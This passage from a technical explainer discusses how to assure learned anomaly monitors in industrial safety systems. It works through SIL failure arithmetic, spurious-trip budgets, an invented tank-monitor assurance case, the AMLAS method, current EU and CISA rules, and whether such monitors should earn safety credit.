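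The probability also has to cover everything between the event and the response. Suppose the sensor fails on 1% of demands, the pump's circuit breaker on 2% and the operator on 10%, all independently. Even if the monitor really missed only 8% of events, the function would fail with probability

$$1 - 0.92 \times 0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.90 \approx 20\%$$

This is twice the upper limit for SIL 1. Replacing the operator with an automatic stop reduces it only to about 11%.

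A float switch and a learned monitor also fail differently. The switch breaks at a random time, and testing and repair restore it. A monitor that misses one kind of event will probably miss it again, and a routine test won't fix that. If the 8% of events it misses are all slow drifts, its probability of missing a slow drift could be close to 100%.

For ordinary software, which also fails systematically, the standards rely on increasingly rigorous development methods instead of a measured failure rate. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that this isn't enough for machine learning, because the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns. Engineers therefore need evidence about the data and the trained model as well as the code.

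Comparing accuracy with an hourly failure rate has a similar problem, because the hourly rate also depends on how often the plant needs the function. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this comparison for railways, contrasting the 80% to 99% accuracy typical of AI models with the far stricter hourly rates in the standards. If a monitor misses 1% of events and there is one event a year, it fails dangerously about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, just outside the SIL 2 band. With one event an hour, the rate is almost 9,000 times higher.

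### Spurious trips, dependability and security

A SIL limits only failures to act. Under IEC 61511, engineers also specify a maximum rate of spurious trips, but the plant chooses the number. For automatic shutdown, this maximum can be harder to meet than the target miss rate.

Suppose a plant can accept one spurious trip in ten years. A monitor that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes about 10.5 million decisions in that time, so if every false positive caused a trip, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10 million. An allowed false positive rate of 0.1% is 10,000 times too high. Conformal calibration at the required rate would need about ten years of normal data.

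A protective relay is a device that opens, or trips, a circuit breaker when it detects a fault on a power line. Power engineers use *dependability* to mean how reliably the relay avoids missing faults, and *security*, which here has nothing to do with hacking, to mean how reliably it avoids false trips. Poor security is dangerous on a grid because tripping a healthy line pushes its load onto neighbouring lines, which may then overload.

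Engineers can trade missed detections against false trips by combining monitors. If two monitors each miss 8% of events, independently of each other, and either can trip the plant, the miss rate falls to 0.6% but false trips nearly double. Requiring both to signal before the plant trips makes false trips much rarer but raises the miss rate to 15%. Two monitors trained on the same recordings will probably miss many of the same events, so adding the second would help less.

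In North America, the mandatory reliability standard PRC-004 requires owners of grid protection equipment to investigate and correct misoperations, which include failures to trip, unnecessary trips and slow trips. It sets no permitted rate for any of them.

### A short assurance case for a tank monitor

This invented case concerns a monitor on the tank described above. An attacker or a faulty sensor could cause the pump to drain the tank in 20 minutes.

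The claim is that the monitor warns the operator of a misleading level reading or a stuck inlet valve early enough to act, with no more than one false alarm a week. The claim applies at normal and high load. During start-up and maintenance, the screen shows that the monitor is off. The model and threshold stay fixed, and engineers repeat the tests after any change to either.

| Event | Target | Evidence | Bound at 95% confidence |
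|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen or falsified level reading | 90% caught within 10 minutes | 29 injected into live data, none missed | Miss rate below 10% |
| Slow drift of the level sensor | 80% caught before the error reaches 50 mm | 22 injected into live data, one missed | Miss rate below 20% |
| Stuck inlet valve | 90% caught within 10 minutes | 46 staged on the real valve, one missed | Miss rate below 10% |
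| False alarm | At most one a week | Six in 90 days of shadow operation | At most 0.92 a week |

Technicians spread the tests over both loads and vary the size of each disturbance, so that the events are not all alike.

Practitioners call the gaps that remain in an assurance case *assurance deficits*, and the case should list them. Here, the controllers never responded to the injected readings, although they would in a real attack. The shadow operation lasted ninety days, so it didn't cover a full year. An attacker who knows how the monitor works might design an attack that it is less likely to detect. The tests also didn't measure whether the operator responds correctly, which matters as much as the alarm.

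If the monitor misses a problem, the float switch stops the pump. The switch hangs in the tank and is wired straight to the pump's starter, so it works whatever the level sensor, controller or network reports. Its failure probability of 1% meets the 2% target without the monitor. The safety calculation therefore gives the monitor no credit for reducing the risk, which is why such modest evidence is enough.

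### AMLAS and its extension to learned controllers

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method for building such cases. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument, and if a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. The last column of the table applies the stages to the tank monitor.

| Stage | Evidence | For the tank monitor |
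|---|---|---|
| Safety scoping | Description of the system, its surroundings and the safety requirements for the learned component | Its role, the two loads and the float switch |
| Safety requirements | Requirements that developers can build and test against | The four targets |
| Data management | Data requirements, their justification and the data | Checks that "normal" recordings are normal and cover both loads |
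| Model learning | Development log, trained model and internal test results | Settings tried and data used to set the threshold |
| Model verification | Results of independent tests | Injected and staged events |
| Model deployment | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour | Shadow operation, with a record of every false alarm and known miss |

AMLAS does not set error rates itself, so the team has to justify its own.

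*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. This matters for plants where a monitor supervises such a controller. Because the controller generates its own data as it acts, the data stage produces plans for training, testing and verification instead of fixed data sets. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it. The requirements concern whole sequences of actions, since a single action is hard to judge safe or unsafe on its own.

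The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach its goal on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide on at most 10% of missions.

| Test | Missions | Reached goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Independent, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
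| Independent, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle appeared to meet every requirement until the independent team tested it from a starting position close to the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the data stage. For a plant monitor, the equivalent would be testing at the loads and fault sizes where detection is hardest.

The passes are less convincing than they look. With 1,000 missions, the margin of error on 60.2% is about three percentage points, so the true success rate could be 57%. The limit on unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the results are averages. Many missions could have exceeded 20 even where the average was 15.9. Where the average was 23.5, at least one mission must have exceeded the limit. A plant's assurance case should compare the target with a confidence bound, and check any limit on single events against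 each event.

### Rules and guidance in late 2026

TR 5469 is still current, but it sets no binding requirements or permitted error rates. It warns that better accuracy generally isn't enough to ensure safety, and that a single metric can hide safety problems. It describes simulation as a good way to explore many scenarios, and physical tests as a way to check the simulation and find unexpected hazards.

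The TS 22440 series, still in development, turns this into a specification. Part 1 sets requirements to use alongside existing safety standards, according to DIN's German project notice, *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 provides guidance, according to BSI's British notice, *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 gives examples, and voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

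The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the definition of a safety component. The new wording, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The provider determines the intended purpose. The regulation also postponed the duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports.

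It isn't always clear which monitors count as high-risk. In its non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission gives an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as an example of a safety component. It does not classify a system that warns a grid control centre of likely outages as high-risk, because the system is one precaution among several and operators decide what to do. It also excludes cybersecurity monitoring that is separate from the physical controls. The tank monitor might well be exempt too, but it would probably become high-risk if the owner removed the float switch and relied on the monitor.

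Article 15 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. It sets no minimum accuracy, and a declared accuracy means little when events are rare. Providers also have to test their systems against metrics and thresholds they define beforehand. They don't have to test in real conditions, but they must monitor performance once the system is in service. The Act calls for standards that help reduce energy use but sets no limit on it.

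In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary guidance recommends testing first on separate equipment, then on realistic setups with hardware in the loop, and only then in production. Operators should know the expected rates of false alarms and missed detections, and compare false alarms with the base rate. They should also set thresholds below which the plant returns to systems without AI. A fictional generator example in the guidance gives figures for network load, downtime and maintenance costs, but requires only that false alarms be "rare". The guidance also refers operators to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary and sets no error rate.

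| Document | Numerical error rate | Field testing | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Limits on failure to act, by SIL | Validation on site and periodic tests | No |
| TR 5469 | None | Recommended alongside simulation | No limit |
| EU AI Act | None, but providers declare accuracy | Optional before sale, monitoring afterwards | Standards to reduce use, no limit |
| CISA guidance | None | Recommended after tests elsewhere | No |
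| PRC-004 | None | Investigation of misoperations in service | No |

A supplier could therefore follow all the AI-specific documents in the table without ever committing to a particular miss rate or false alarm rate.

### Should a learned monitor carry safety credit?

Opponents argue that a learned monitor should only add to conventional protection, because its misses are systematic, real events are too rare to measure them, and each retraining weakens the existing evidence. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* reports that railways don't currently use AI where lives depend on it, for example to detect obstacles on the track. CISA cautions that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions alone and that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Blakely notes that operators also have to retrain and requalify a detector when they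 move it to a different process.

Supporters can reply that safety engineers already credit imperfect protection. For example, engineers commonly assume that an operator who receives an alarm will fail one time in ten. Some events, such as replayed readings from several sensors, may have no cheap conventional safeguard. Plants also tend to test and maintain the equipment their safety case relies on, so a monitor that receives no credit may be the first to lose its maintenance budget.

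Suppose the tank's owner replaces the float switch with a cheaper one that fails on 10% of demands, and takes credit for the monitor and operator, who together fail on 20%. If the failures are independent, both protections fail on 2% of demands, which just meets the target. But if a shared cause, such as a power cut, disables both on 2% of demands, the total rises to about 3.5%, which misses the target. The argument for credit therefore depends as much on the failures being independent as on the monitor's miss rate.

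*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) suggests a compromise for cars, in which a simpler, formally verifiable monitor watches a complex AI component and triggers a safe state when that component fails. This is a good design, but trust in it depends mostly on the verified monitor. It doesn't support giving credit to a learned monitor, especially one that supervises a learned controller, since neither would be simple enough to verify.

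The opponents currently have the better case at SIL 2 and above, because no plant has had enough dangerous events to show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of them. A small credit is more defensible if technicians can stage the event safely, the model stays fixed, and the monitor shares no sensor or power supply with the other protection. IEC 61511 already limits the credit for protection within the ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction in risk, and a learned monitor shouldn't get more than that.

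Operators may rely on a monitor even if the assurance case gives it no credit. Those who trust it may check the gauges less often, a danger that CISA's guidance also raises. A plant that claims its monitor is only an addition should be able to switch it off for a week and still meet its safety target, and its operators should be able to spot a draining tank without it.
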